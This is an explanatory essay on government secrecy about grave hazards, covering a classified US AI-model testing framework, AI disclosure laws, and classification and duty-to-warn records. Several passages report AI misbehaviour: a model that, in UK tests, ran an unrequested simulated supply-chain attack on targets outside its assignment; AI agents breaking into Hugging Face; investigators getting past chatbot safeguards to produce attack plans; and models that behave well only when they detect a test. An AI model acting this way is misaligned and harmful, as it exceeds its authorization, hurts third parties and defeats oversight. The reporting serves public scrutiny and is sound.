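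It is unclear whether the framework itself is classified. The executive order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. In August a White House official told Axios that officials wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. By October the government was claiming the exemption for properly classified information. Officials may have classified the text after the request arrived, which the rules allow under some conditions, or the seven pages may quote the secret threshold. If they quote the threshold, the government would normally have to release the other parts, but it told Protect Democracy that it could not separate them. A judge can read the pages in private to check. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

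According to the letter, the messages about trusted partners begin on June 25, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had completed the written rules. The index lists no clearinghouse terms. Officials may not have written any, or may not have found them.

None of the four items in the narrowed request is a test result. If Protect Democracy wins the release of all four, Americans will learn how the government reviews a model and who gets it first, but not how dangerous the reviewers found it.

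### The case for keeping it secret, and against

When Trump signed the order, the White House said it wanted AI companies to share their most capable cyber models so that the government could protect critical infrastructure and its own networks. PBS reported that the White House insisted it was not overseeing all new models, which it thought would chill free speech and innovation. In the October letter, officials argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". They also said they had drawn up the list of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists.

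There are strong reasons to keep the test questions secret. An AI company can train a model on a published test, deliberately or not, after which the model's score means little. A foreign intelligence service could also infer from the questions which kinds of attack the NSA considers possible, and which of the service's own methods the NSA hasn't noticed. A thief could use the names of trusted partners to find an unreleased model. These reasons wouldn't justify hiding the legal authority for the framework, and the government doesn't claim they do. It relies on the exemption for internal advice to withhold that information.

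More than two dozen organisations asked the White House in September to publish the framework. They wrote that the government had a "fundamental responsibility" to share the terms of its reviews, according to Semafor. The signatories to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer group, to the free-market R Street Institute. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute broadly welcomed the executive order but told PBS he was concerned about how vaguely it defined the models that would face scrutiny.

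Some critics worry mainly about favouritism. El-Mallawany told Marcus that criteria known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption". A small company can't easily show that officials treated a larger rival better if it has never seen the rules. Others doubt the tests themselves. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out that nobody outside can judge whether the benchmarks are any good. A model could pass a weak test without the public knowing that the test was weak.

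A Semafor columnist partly defended the secrecy in August. He agreed that secret testing does not inspire confidence, and noted that nobody approves medicines or tests cars this way. But he argued that the government had no serious safety assessment to conceal yet, because researchers don't know how to certify a large AI model as safe and most of the expertise is in private companies. He thought the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber tools, which it would reasonably want to keep private.

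He may be right about August, and seven pages is short for a rulebook. But if so, the government hasn't found out how dangerous the models are, which is a different problem from concealment. The easiest way to show this would be to publish the framework. Readers could then see whether the tests cover only hacking, or also biological weapons and the risk that people lose control of a model.

### What governments did publish

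The British government's AI Security Institute has continued to publish. On September 28 it reported on tests of a pre-release version of Astra, the model OpenAI had also submitted for the American review. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, the model carried out a simulated supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). The institute had not asked for this attack, and the targets were outside the model's assignment. The model completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

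These figures are hazard information. Companies and the public can learn from them that the model may attack systems nobody asked it to touch, but a criminal can't use them to build anything. The safeguards were off during the tests, so the figures don't show how often the released product would do the same. Britain published them more than three weeks after OpenAI began giving customers access, too late for those first customers. Even so, Britain published a worrying result about an American model without an obvious loss to anyone's security, and the United States has published nothing comparable from its own review.

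In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, cited a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that the two countries' institutes had also carried out together. The institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department why CAISI could not publish its assessments and why the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders.

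By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it still had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would let politicians soften its findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A staff shortage could explain slow publication, but it would not explain an instruction to stop publishing.

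Some of the centre's work still reached the public through a partner. In October the company Scale AI published results from DualChem, a test it had developed with the centre. The test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale kept the test data private so that companies couldn't train on it. The NSA could also publish results from its cyber benchmarks while keeping the test data private, at least for models already on sale.

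On November 18 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published its own findings. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that the office's investigators got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and developed detailed plans for attacks. All four chatbots were already on the market, so a would-be terrorist could have tried them himself, though the news might encourage him. The companies now face public pressure to fix them. Because the office answers to Congress rather than the White House, it has less reason to protect the administration's policy of light regulation.

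The administration has also asked companies to check themselves. On December 3, it met with six companies that had signed a voluntary AI safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to aim for a review by independent board members by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The milestones the White House announced don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

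### Who may read a company's reports

In some places, private AI companies now have a clearer legal duty to disclose risks than American officials who test the same models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models and puts most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Companies can black out trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why.

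Other reports under SB 53 go only to officials. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from unreleased models they use internally. State public-records law does not apply to these reports. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

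The public can read about models on sale, but the government keeps secret the most worrying documents, which cover accidents and unreleased models. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Companies may report more candidly if rivals can't read their reports, and a description of an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so companies don't have to assess what a federal agency might lawfully do with their models.

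New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds reporting duties in a third state.

These deadlines depend on when a company realises what has happened. On July 11, 2026, AI agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face told the public on July 16. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that the attackers were probably its own agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in late August. Starting from July 20, a 72-hour deadline would have run until July 23 and a 15-day deadline until August 4, more than three weeks after the attack began. California's deadline may not have applied. Apart from catastrophes,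 the state's definition of a critical incident mostly requires a death or an injury. A break-in that hurts nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The European Union's AI Act, which covers 27 countries, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to assess those risks and report serious incidents without undue delay to a single regulator, the European AI Office. Officials must protect trade secrets and security interests, so the public will mostly not see these reports. The Act's register of high-risk AI systems also has a section closed to the public, which covers uses in policing, migration and border control.

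The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army, the Act still covers the civilian use. Even a very dangerous system is exempt if a defence ministry commissions it only for itself. The exclusion exists largely because the EU has limited power over its members' national security, but it removes the duty to report in an area where governments are already most secretive.

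### Should AI research itself be secret?

All these laws concern models that are finished or under development. Some people want the government to control the underlying discoveries too. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American law might let agencies classify AI research, including research done outside government, much as the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapons data.

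Supporters of secrecy cite Szilard's success in keeping the graphite measurement from Germany. They also note that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is publicly known to have one. Controls on finished AI models would be of limited use if anyone could read how to make another. In a hypothetical case, a dangerous model costs a billion dollars to train, and only ten companies can afford it. If somebody publishes a method that cuts the cost to ten million dollars, thousands of organisations could train one. An agency that had classified the method would have gained some years to prepare.

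The nuclear precedent is limited because secrecy was not the only barrier to building a bomb. A bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make even for somebody who knows how a bomb works. Mark and Scher themselves note that nuclear weapons required infrastructure as well as discoveries, and they compare advanced computer chips with fissile material. If chip controls are the main barrier stopping others from building dangerous models, classifying research adds less protection. AI research is also harder to keep secret because researchers work in many countries and change employers often, whereas the Manhattan Project could confine many of its scientists to secured sites.

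The US Constitution is another obstacle. A ban on publishing a research paper would be a prior restraint, a government order that blocks speech or publication in advance, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher think the government could defend one only by showing that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. That would be hard to show for most AI papers, because any danger they pose is years away and depends on what many other people do with them.

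Judge Warren blocked *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article, but he was applying a specific statute to a weapon that everyone knew would work, and no appeals court ruled on his decision. No statute classifies AI research as soon as it is produced, and Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass one. A president couldn't easily impose such a rule alone, because the existing order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls.

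Courts haven't settled how far the right to free speech protects software. In the 1990s the government told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal district court agreed with him that software can be speech. On Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version that only a machine reads, and the Supreme Court never took up the case. They infer that the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind an AI model but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. If so, the government could more easily restrict the release of a finished model than ban a paper about how to build one. It could also require approval before release, provided developers had a fair procedure and could go to court.

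A secrecy law for AI research would also hide hazard information unless Congress wrote it carefully. Suppose a university team finds that a widely used model behaves well when it detects a test and badly otherwise. The public needs to know this, but the team's paper also explains how the model detects tests, which could help someone train a more deceptive model. Under nuclear rules, information "solely" about health and safety is presumed unclassified, and very little of the best AI safety research would meet that condition.

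Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, objects to secrecy for different reasons. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he considers a company or government that builds AGI, an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every kind of mental work, and tells almost nobody. He thinks this would be unsafe because a small group, under pressure to hurry, would have to judge alone whether the system would do what its makers intended. Outside researchers who might spot a mistake wouldn't know there was anything to check. He also thinks it would be unethical because whoever controlled the system could gain enormous power before the public, or even most of the government, had a chance to object.

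Kokotajlo's safety argument fits what happened at Chernobyl, where the designers knew of a flaw that the operators hadn't learned about. Publicity could alarm rivals into cutting corners, as happens in some of the race models, and could reveal to thieves what is worth stealing. But his argument only requires developers to disclose what the system can do, what goals they have trained it to pursue, and why they believe it is safe, not to publish their methods or weights. Some of this information would still reveal to a rival how far ahead they are.

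Reviewers with clearances could do part of the same job, as the Drell panel did for nuclear weapons. They could look for mistakes without giving information to a foreign laboratory. They would help much less against Kokotajlo's second danger if they answered to the people who controlled the system or had no right to tell Congress what they found.

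## Is concealment systematic?

American, Soviet, Danish and Chinese officials have all hidden grave dangers from the public, sometimes without a good security reason. Calling this concealment systematic could mean that it happens often, that officials hide hazards more than other sensitive information, or that the rules would produce the same concealment whoever was in office. These cases don't establish any of the three, and testing them requires counts and fair comparisons. The US classification system is a good place to start because the government has published figures about it for decades.

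### What the American figures count

US officials made 53,425 original classification decisions in fiscal year 2015, each creating a new secret, according to infoDOCKET's *Access to Information* (2016). Derivative classification, which copies those decisions into other documents, produces far more classified material. *Overclassification overkill* (Cuillier, 2023) puts the total at about 50 million records a year. Cuillier doesn't show how he got that figure, but it is close to the last count of derivative decisions that Hathaway gives. If the 53,425 and 50 million figures are both roughly right, only about one classification in a thousand involves a new judgment about harm.

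Fewer people can now make that judgment. The number fell from 2,362 in fiscal year 2011, then the lowest on record, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012), to 1,661 in fiscal year 2024, according to the latest report from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). This 30% fall may have made little difference to the public. At one agency, ISOO inspectors found four people who held the authority but had not used it in nearly 15 years. Removing their authority would lower the count without making any more information public.

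ISOO's latest report gives neither the total number of classification decisions nor a rate of overclassification. Overclassification means classifying information whose release would do no real harm, or classifying it at a higher level than it needs. Carol Haave, a Pentagon security official, told Congress in 2004 that about half of classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the September 11 commission, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read for the commission should not have been secret. Cuillier gives a figure of 90%, which he attributes to experts and members of Congress, again without explaining how it was derived.

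The difference between 50% and 90% of 50 million records a year is 20 million. Haave and Kean may have accurately judged the files they knew, but neither drew a random sample and asked independent reviewers to assess it. Kean read mostly about terrorism, so he could learn little from those files about how officials treat reactor safety.

ISOO's inspections come closer to a measurement. In fiscal year 2024 its staff examined 161 classified documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them. The most common problem was a missing list of sources, but a document without one may still warrant classification. The sample was also unusual, because four of the five agencies mostly used information that other agencies had classified, and most of the hundreds of classified documents that one agency had reported creating were email replies and forwards.

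The inspectors also checked nine classification guides, and eight broke the rules in some way. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgment. Faults in a guide are probably more serious than faults in individual documents, since everyone who follows a bad guide repeats its mistakes.

In the same year, the interagency appeals panel ruled on 33 documents that people outside government had asked to see, and released 26 of them at least in part. This is weaker evidence of overclassification than it seems, because people choose to appeal over documents they think the government should release, and many of those documents are old. One set concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. Officials may have had good reasons for secrecy at the time that no longer applied sixty years later. The panel received only one challenge from cleared staff that year, and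 it upheld the classification.

Some errors risk exposing information rather than concealing it. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, quoted an earlier finding by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) that agencies were making more mistakes as more records awaited declassification review, and that these mistakes put classified information at risk.

These figures, like Hathaway's counts, don't separate hazard information from other classified information. An estimate that a warhead might explode in a fire and a forwarded email about a meeting each count as one classified document. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) shows that the board, which advises the president, made overclassification a priority without measuring it. The board did single out a 7,000-word summary of the intelligence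 on al-Qaeda that went into the president's daily briefings in the three years before the September 11 attacks. The summary was still secret more than two decades later, against the 9/11 Commission's stated wishes. It is an example of hazard information kept secret long after the attacks had happened, but it is only one document.

### A million diplomatic cables

The historian Matthew Connelly, who warns about the build-up of secrets, co-wrote a study of how officials decide what to classify, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016). He and his colleagues trained a program to predict the markings on 981,083 State Department cables from 1973 to 1978. Diplomats had marked about 62,000 of them Secret, 270,000 Confidential, 280,000 Limited Official Use and 368,000 Unclassified. Limited Official Use, which had no agreed definition, was a way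 to withhold cables without classifying them.

The program turned each cable into numbers, mainly by counting how often each of 15,000 common words appeared in it. It also used the sender and recipient, the subject line, the office responsible and the keywords that officials had attached. Seven standard algorithms classified each cable, and a weighted vote combined the results. To check that the program wasn't just memorising cables, the researchers divided them into three parts, trained it on two and tested it on the third, repeating this until each part had been used for testing.

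The table gives the results for three tasks. The last column is the accuracy of a lazy program that always guesses the commoner answer.

| Task | Share of the more secret cables it caught | Share of its "more secret" labels that were right | Accuracy | Accuracy of the lazy program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Confidential and Secret from Unclassified | 92% | 93% | 93% | 53% |
| Tell all three restricted markings from Unclassified | 90% | 89% | 87% | 62% |
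| Tell Secret from everything else | 62% | 80% | 97% | 94% |

The 97% accuracy in the bottom row is only three points above the 94% that a program would score by never calling anything Secret. The real program missed 38% of the Secret cables. It did much better at telling classified cables from unclassified ones, so diplomats can't have been marking them at random.

However, predictable markings aren't necessarily correct. If every diplomat stamped "Secret" on any cable containing the word "missile", a program could learn to predict the stamps perfectly, even though many of them would be unnecessary.

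Souza and colleagues looked at cables where the program disagreed with the official. In hundreds of them, the message was plainly classified but somebody had entered the wrong marking in the database. Others had been sent unclassified, including one that passed on what a confidential informant in Cyprus had told American diplomats about the kidnapping of the president's son. Experts with clearances thought some of these would have been highly sensitive. Conversely, a cable marked Secret confirmed a hotel booking in Egypt for two visitors, although a booking can be sensitive if the visitors are on a secret mission. Nobody had run a controlled experiment to see how often officials would give the same document the same marking, so it is hard to tell an official's mistake from an honest difference of opinion.

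The cables give some support to the structural reading. Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 promising an open foreign policy, yet the share of cables marked Secret hardly changed from the years when Henry Kissinger ran the State Department.

A new leader seems to have made a large difference to secrecy at the Energy Department. In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, disclosed 204 unannounced nuclear tests, along with details of experiments in which doctors had injected patients with plutonium. The Atomic Energy Act had not changed. But the Cold War had ended, so officials had less to fear from disclosure, and this example doesn't show how much of the change was due to O'Leary.

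Particular people may also have caused some of the gaps in the cable archive. The text of 128,026 cables is missing from the database, and 22% of Secret messages are missing compared with 6.5% of those marked Unclassified or Limited Official Use. Several gaps coincide with controversial decisions by Kissinger, such as his support for the military coup in Argentina in March 1976, and the gaps ended when he left office. Souza and colleagues don't claim to know why the messages disappeared. The National Archives says the State Department lost some while moving data between computer systems and intentionally deleted others.

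The study's closest evidence about hazards is its keyword counts. Only 11 of the 4,763 cables with the keyword "environment" were Secret, about 0.2%, compared with 46% of those about missiles. But the keywords identify a cable's subject, not whether it warned of a danger. Many of the environment cables may have dealt with conferences and treaties, and a missile cable might describe the risk of an accident or the American position in arms talks. The low figure therefore doesn't show that officials were open about environmental dangers. The researchers also had no Top Secret cables, and estimates of weapon accidents would mostly have been in other agencies' files.

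The cables do suggest that American diplomats may have failed to gather information about human rights abuses, which is a different problem from hiding it. About 6% of cables on ten Latin American countries mentioned human rights, compared with fewer than 1% of those on nine Middle Eastern countries, even though the two regions were about equally repressive by one widely used index. Diplomats wrote least about abuses where the rivalry with Moscow was most intense.

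### Assessments withheld and assessments published

A better test of bias is to compare published and withheld government assessments of similar dangers.

In late 2022, Australia's Office of National Intelligence completed an assessment of how climate change threatens the country's security, and the government classified it. According to *Facing climate catastrophe, secrecy is the last thing we need*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told parliament in August 2023 that he made "no apologies for not releasing national security advice". He added that plenty of material on the subject was already public. In December 2024, officials secretly briefed some independent members of parliament. One of them, Senator David Pocock, called what the agencies expected "frankly terrifying".

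*Government refuses to articulate 'frankly terrifying' security risks*, published in Pearls and Irritations, argues that ministers hid the assessment because it would make their support for coal and gas look absurd. That is possible, but governments commonly withhold intelligence advice whatever it contains. By early 2025 the government had released no version of the assessment. In September 2025 it published a separate assessment of climate risks inside Australia, which projected steep rises in deaths from heat.

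Britain published its security assessment of ecosystem collapse in January 2026, after a freedom-of-information request. Newspapers reported that the prime minister's office had stopped publication the previous autumn, and that the published text had been shortened. The published text still warned that every ecosystem critical to British security was on a path to collapse. The public doesn't know how much of the delay was meant to protect intelligence and how much was meant to avoid bad headlines.

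Exercise Cygnus was a British rehearsal for a flu pandemic in October 2016. The report on it, finished in July 2017, concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not good enough for a severe pandemic. The health department refused to release the report. The *Guardian* published a leaked copy in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the government published it that October. Pozen would call the report a fairly shallow secret, because within weeks of the exercise England's chief medical officer had mentioned it at a conference and said the country could not have coped with the number of bodies.

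Meanwhile the same government was telling the public how bad a flu pandemic could be. Since 2008 it has published a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the main dangers to the country. The September 2017 edition, published two months after the Cygnus report, warned that a flu pandemic might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. Officials published the possible death toll but withheld the evidence that they weren't ready for it, which suggests they were trying to shield their own performance from scrutiny more than to hide the hazard. They could reply that people admit weaknesses more freely in an exercise if the results stay private.

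The register has since become more open. A House of Lords committee complained in 2021 that the government kept too much of its risk planning secret. The 2023 edition gave a likelihood and an impact for 89 risks, with less detail on some deliberate attacks. An updated edition followed in January 2025. The full assessment remains classified, but the register lists most of the dangers ministers plan for.

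A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next thirty years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) produced it at the RAND Corporation for the Department of Homeland Security, and their report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, is public. It states that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that estimates of its probability this century range from negligible to more than 80%. The researchers expected a volcanic eruption of the largest kind about once in 15,000 years, and found little evidence for judging the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. They thought catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade.

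The department had been less open with an earlier assessment. In 2011 it published a summary of its Strategic National Risk Assessment, which ranked dangers such as floods, disease outbreaks and terrorist attacks. The summary listed the dangers, but the analysis of how likely each was and how much damage it might do stayed classified. An unclassified version reportedly existed by 2015. Truthout's *Key Assessment of Climate Threats, Cyberwar and Terrorism Goes “Missing” Under Trump* reports that when a watchdog group requested it in 2017, two offices referred the request to each other, and one then closed it without producing anything. The group suspected that the administration was hiding inconvenient findings about the climate, but the same thing could have happened if the agency had lost track of the document.

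These comparisons count against a simple version of the bias reading, in which officials hide a danger because it is frightening. The RAND assessment and the British register are both frightening, yet they were still published. The withheld documents differed in other ways, since the Australian assessment came from an intelligence agency and the Cygnus report graded the government's own preparations. Willis and colleagues were outside analysts summarising what was known, so publishing their work probably revealed few secrets. A fair test would compare two intelligence assessments that drew on similar sources, one reassuring and one alarming.

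### The secrets that never came out

The few assessments above are also a biased sample, because any that stayed completely hidden could not be included.

Suppose a country's officials promptly announce 160 grave dangers over fifty years and hide some others. Historians write about every hidden danger that comes to light but only one in eight of the announced ones, because a prompt announcement makes a dull story. The table shows two countries whose history books would be the same.

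| | Mostly open country | Secretive country |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers announced promptly | 160 | 160 |
| Dangers hidden | 40 | 200 |
| Share of hidden dangers that later come out | 50% | 10% |
| Announced dangers in the books | 20 | 20 |
| Hidden dangers in the books | 20 | 20 |
| True share hidden | 20% | 56% |

In both countries, half the dangers in the books are ones that officials hid. A reader would badly overestimate concealment in the open country and slightly underestimate it in the secretive one. The general relation is

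hidden ÷ announced in the books = (hidden ÷ announced in reality) × (chance that a hidden danger gets into the books ÷ chance that an announced one does).

Historians can use old newspapers to estimate what share of announcements they have written about, but they can't estimate what share of secrets come out without knowing how many there were. The claim that concealment is frequent is therefore untested, and further scandals can't test it because they don't show how many secrets remain hidden.

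Recent secrets are the hardest to count. Suppose officials hid ten dangers in 1976 and ten more in 2021, and each secret has a 3% chance of coming out in any year. By 2026 the public would know of about eight of the ten from 1976 but only one or two of the ten from 2021. Anyone comparing the two lists would wrongly think governments had become far more honest. Known delays also understate how long secrets last, because they leave out secrets that are still hidden. The 52 years between the Goldsboro crash and the release of Parker Jones's memo is the longest delay among secrets that have come out, but some that are still hidden may have lasted longer.

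The American AI testing framework is too recent to be evidence for or against systematic concealment, because nobody outside the government knows whether the secret material contains a grave warning.

Complete internal lists of accidents would help show whether concealment is systematic. The journalist Eric Schlosser found records of at least 700 significant accidents and incidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968. The Pentagon's public list includes 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. The lists use different definitions, and many of the 700 incidents were minor, so officials did not necessarily conceal nearly 700 near-disasters. But an internal list is a much better starting point than a collection of scandals because it includes events that never became famous.

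### A study that could settle it

A researcher could measure how often officials hid dangers by drawing 100 incidents at random from the longer list and checking the public statements about each against the files. If officials had hidden a serious danger in 40 of them, the true rate for that programme would probably lie between 30% and 50%. The result wouldn't apply to biology or AI, but it would be the first measured rate of concealment for any catastrophic technology.

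To test for bias, a researcher would take a random sample from an index of everything one weapons laboratory wrote between, say, 1950 and 1975, including records that are still secret. Two readers, working separately and without knowing whether the government had released a paragraph, would record whether it warned of a danger, how much it revealed about weapon design and whether it would embarrass anyone. Readers with clearances could score the secret records and report only the scores. If the two readers often disagreed, the researcher would need clearer definitions before going further.

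The researcher could then compare warnings with performance paragraphs that contain similar design detail. For example, a paragraph on how often a bomb's parachute fails could be paired with one on how accurately the bomb lands. If officials had released 60% of the performance paragraphs within 25 years but only 50% of the warnings, that would be evidence of bias. Distinguishing a gap that size from chance would take about 390 paragraphs of each kind, by the usual statistical standards. If only one document in a hundred contains a warning, people would have to read about 39,000 documents to find 390 warnings. A program like the cable classifier could pick out the documents likely to contain warnings, as long as people also checked a sample of the documents it rejected.

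The calculation would have to include paragraphs that are still secret, counting them as unreleased after however many years had passed. Leaving them out would bring back the selection problem. The embarrassment scores would help show whether officials were hiding dangers in general or only the ones that made them look bad. No sample of documents, however large, would reveal a study nobody carried out, like the missing estimates of fire damage from nuclear weapons.

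Testing the structural reading requires a change of rules that didn't coincide with a change of officials, as happened in the United States in the early 1980s. Jimmy Carter's 1978 order required officials to leave information unclassified if they had reasonable doubt about classifying it. Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, but his order, which required officials in doubt to protect the information until someone decided, took effect only in August 1982. His appointees therefore worked under Carter's rules for about a year and a half. If the share of warnings marked secret rose between 1980 and 1981, the new officials would be the likelier cause. A rise between 1981 and 1983 would more likely be due to the new rules, unless something else, such as worsening relations with the Soviet Union, had made officials more cautious at the same time.

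## Existing duties to disclose and their security exceptions

Carter's and Reagan's classification orders gave officials opposite instructions for doubtful cases, but both forbade them to classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes. The order in force today states this ban in nearly the same words as Reagan's 1982 order. Other rules go further and require governments to tell somebody about a danger. Most have a security exception, a clause that releases a government from the duty when it invokes national security. Others don't cover certain military dangers at all.

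### The ban on hiding mistakes

Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying any information, or keeping it classified, to hide error or prevent embarrassment. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. An agency head who learns of a violation must correct it promptly and notify the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), but the order doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

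If an official challenges a document's classification, her agency must provide an impartial reviewer and protect her from retaliation. She can then appeal to the interagency panel, though few challenges get that far. If the panel agrees with her, the agency head can appeal to the president, and the document stays secret until he decides.

ISOO reports any violation it finds to the head of the agency responsible. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal, but it is up to the agency to impose them on its own people. In 2011 J. William Leonard, a former director of ISOO, asked for sanctions against the officials who had classified a document in the leak prosecution of Thomas Drake, a former National Security Agency executive. Leonard said he had never seen a more deliberate case of improper classification, but no publicly known punishment followed.

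The order creates no right that a citizen can enforce in court, but freedom-of-information law offers an indirect route. In 1971 the government planned to explode a five-megaton bomb under Amchitka, an Alaskan island, and critics feared an earthquake or a tsunami. Congresswoman Patsy Mink and 32 colleagues sued for officials' secret advice about the test. The bomb was exploded before the case was decided, and no tsunami followed. In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), the Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether a document should have been classified. Congress changed the law the next year, and the law's exemption for classified records now covers only those that are "in fact properly classified", as quoted in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*.

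Judges can examine a classification decision, but they usually accept a detailed written statement from the agency. A requester who suspects a cover-up has to prove the official's motive for classifying a record, and the official can nearly always give a legitimate reason too. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York let the CIA withhold records about waterboarding even though the president had declared the practice illegal.

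A separate privilege lets the government withhold state secrets in court. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilian engineers killed in the crash, without any judge reading it first. The daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and said little about the secret equipment on board. In 2005 an appeals court refused to reopen the case, reasoning that the Air Force could have been worried about revealing details of the bomber itself.

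### A duty to warn

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental information, requires governments to warn people about any imminent threat to health or the environment, whether natural or man-made. A public authority that holds information people could use to protect themselves must give it "immediately and without delay" to those who may be affected.

Governments may refuse to release environmental information, including warnings, if disclosure would harm international relations, national defence or public security. But they have to interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. If the analyst's weapon test went wrong in a country bound by these rules, the defence ministry couldn't keep silent just because the weapon was secret. It would need to show that telling people to stay indoors would do harm, and that this harm outweighed their safety.

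A one-in-two-hundred chance of disaster next spring would probably not count as an imminent threat, so residents would have to request the estimate and wait up to a month for an answer, or up to two months if the request was complicated.

Anyone can complain to the treaty's compliance committee, which makes recommendations but can't order a release. In 2017 it found that Slovakia had broken the convention by declaring whole categories of nuclear information confidential without considering the public interest in each case.

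National bodies can sometimes order disclosure. In 2025 Scotland's information commissioner ordered the release of files about Coulport, the base where Britain stores its nuclear warheads. The files showed that old pipes had burst and that slightly radioactive water had reached the sea. The commissioner thought that most of the material threatened reputations rather than national security. The leak was too small to endanger anyone, but the journalists who asked for the files had fought for six years to get them, which is too long for a law meant to provide prompt warnings.

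More than 40 countries have joined the Aarhus Convention, nearly all in Europe and Central Asia. Only two of the nine states with nuclear weapons, Britain and France, have joined.

### The bunkers at West Loch

The United States' National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires an agency proposing a major action that would significantly affect the environment to write and publish a detailed statement of the effects before it acts. Since 2023, agencies have normally had two years to finish a statement. The Act makes publication subject to freedom-of-information law, so classified parts can stay secret.

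In the 1970s the Navy decided to build 48 ammunition bunkers at West Loch, near Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. They could hold nuclear weapons, but the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to put any there. Local campaigners sued for a full statement of the risks, pointing out that aircraft using Honolulu's airport flew close by. As a compromise, an appeals court told the Navy to describe the effects of storing nuclear weapons there as a hypothetical case, without saying whether it planned to do so.

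The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Act was meant to make officials consider the environment and to inform the public. Congress had made the duty to inform the public subject to freedom-of-information law, so the Navy didn't have to publish classified facts. It still had to consider the environment, and would have to write an environmental impact statement for its own use if it proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch. But whether it had proposed this was secret, so no court could establish that it had to write the statement. Rehnquist concluded that the Navy's compliance was "beyond judicial scrutiny". Justices Harry Blackmun and William Brennan agreed with the result but stressed that the Navy should publish whatever it could separate from the secrets.

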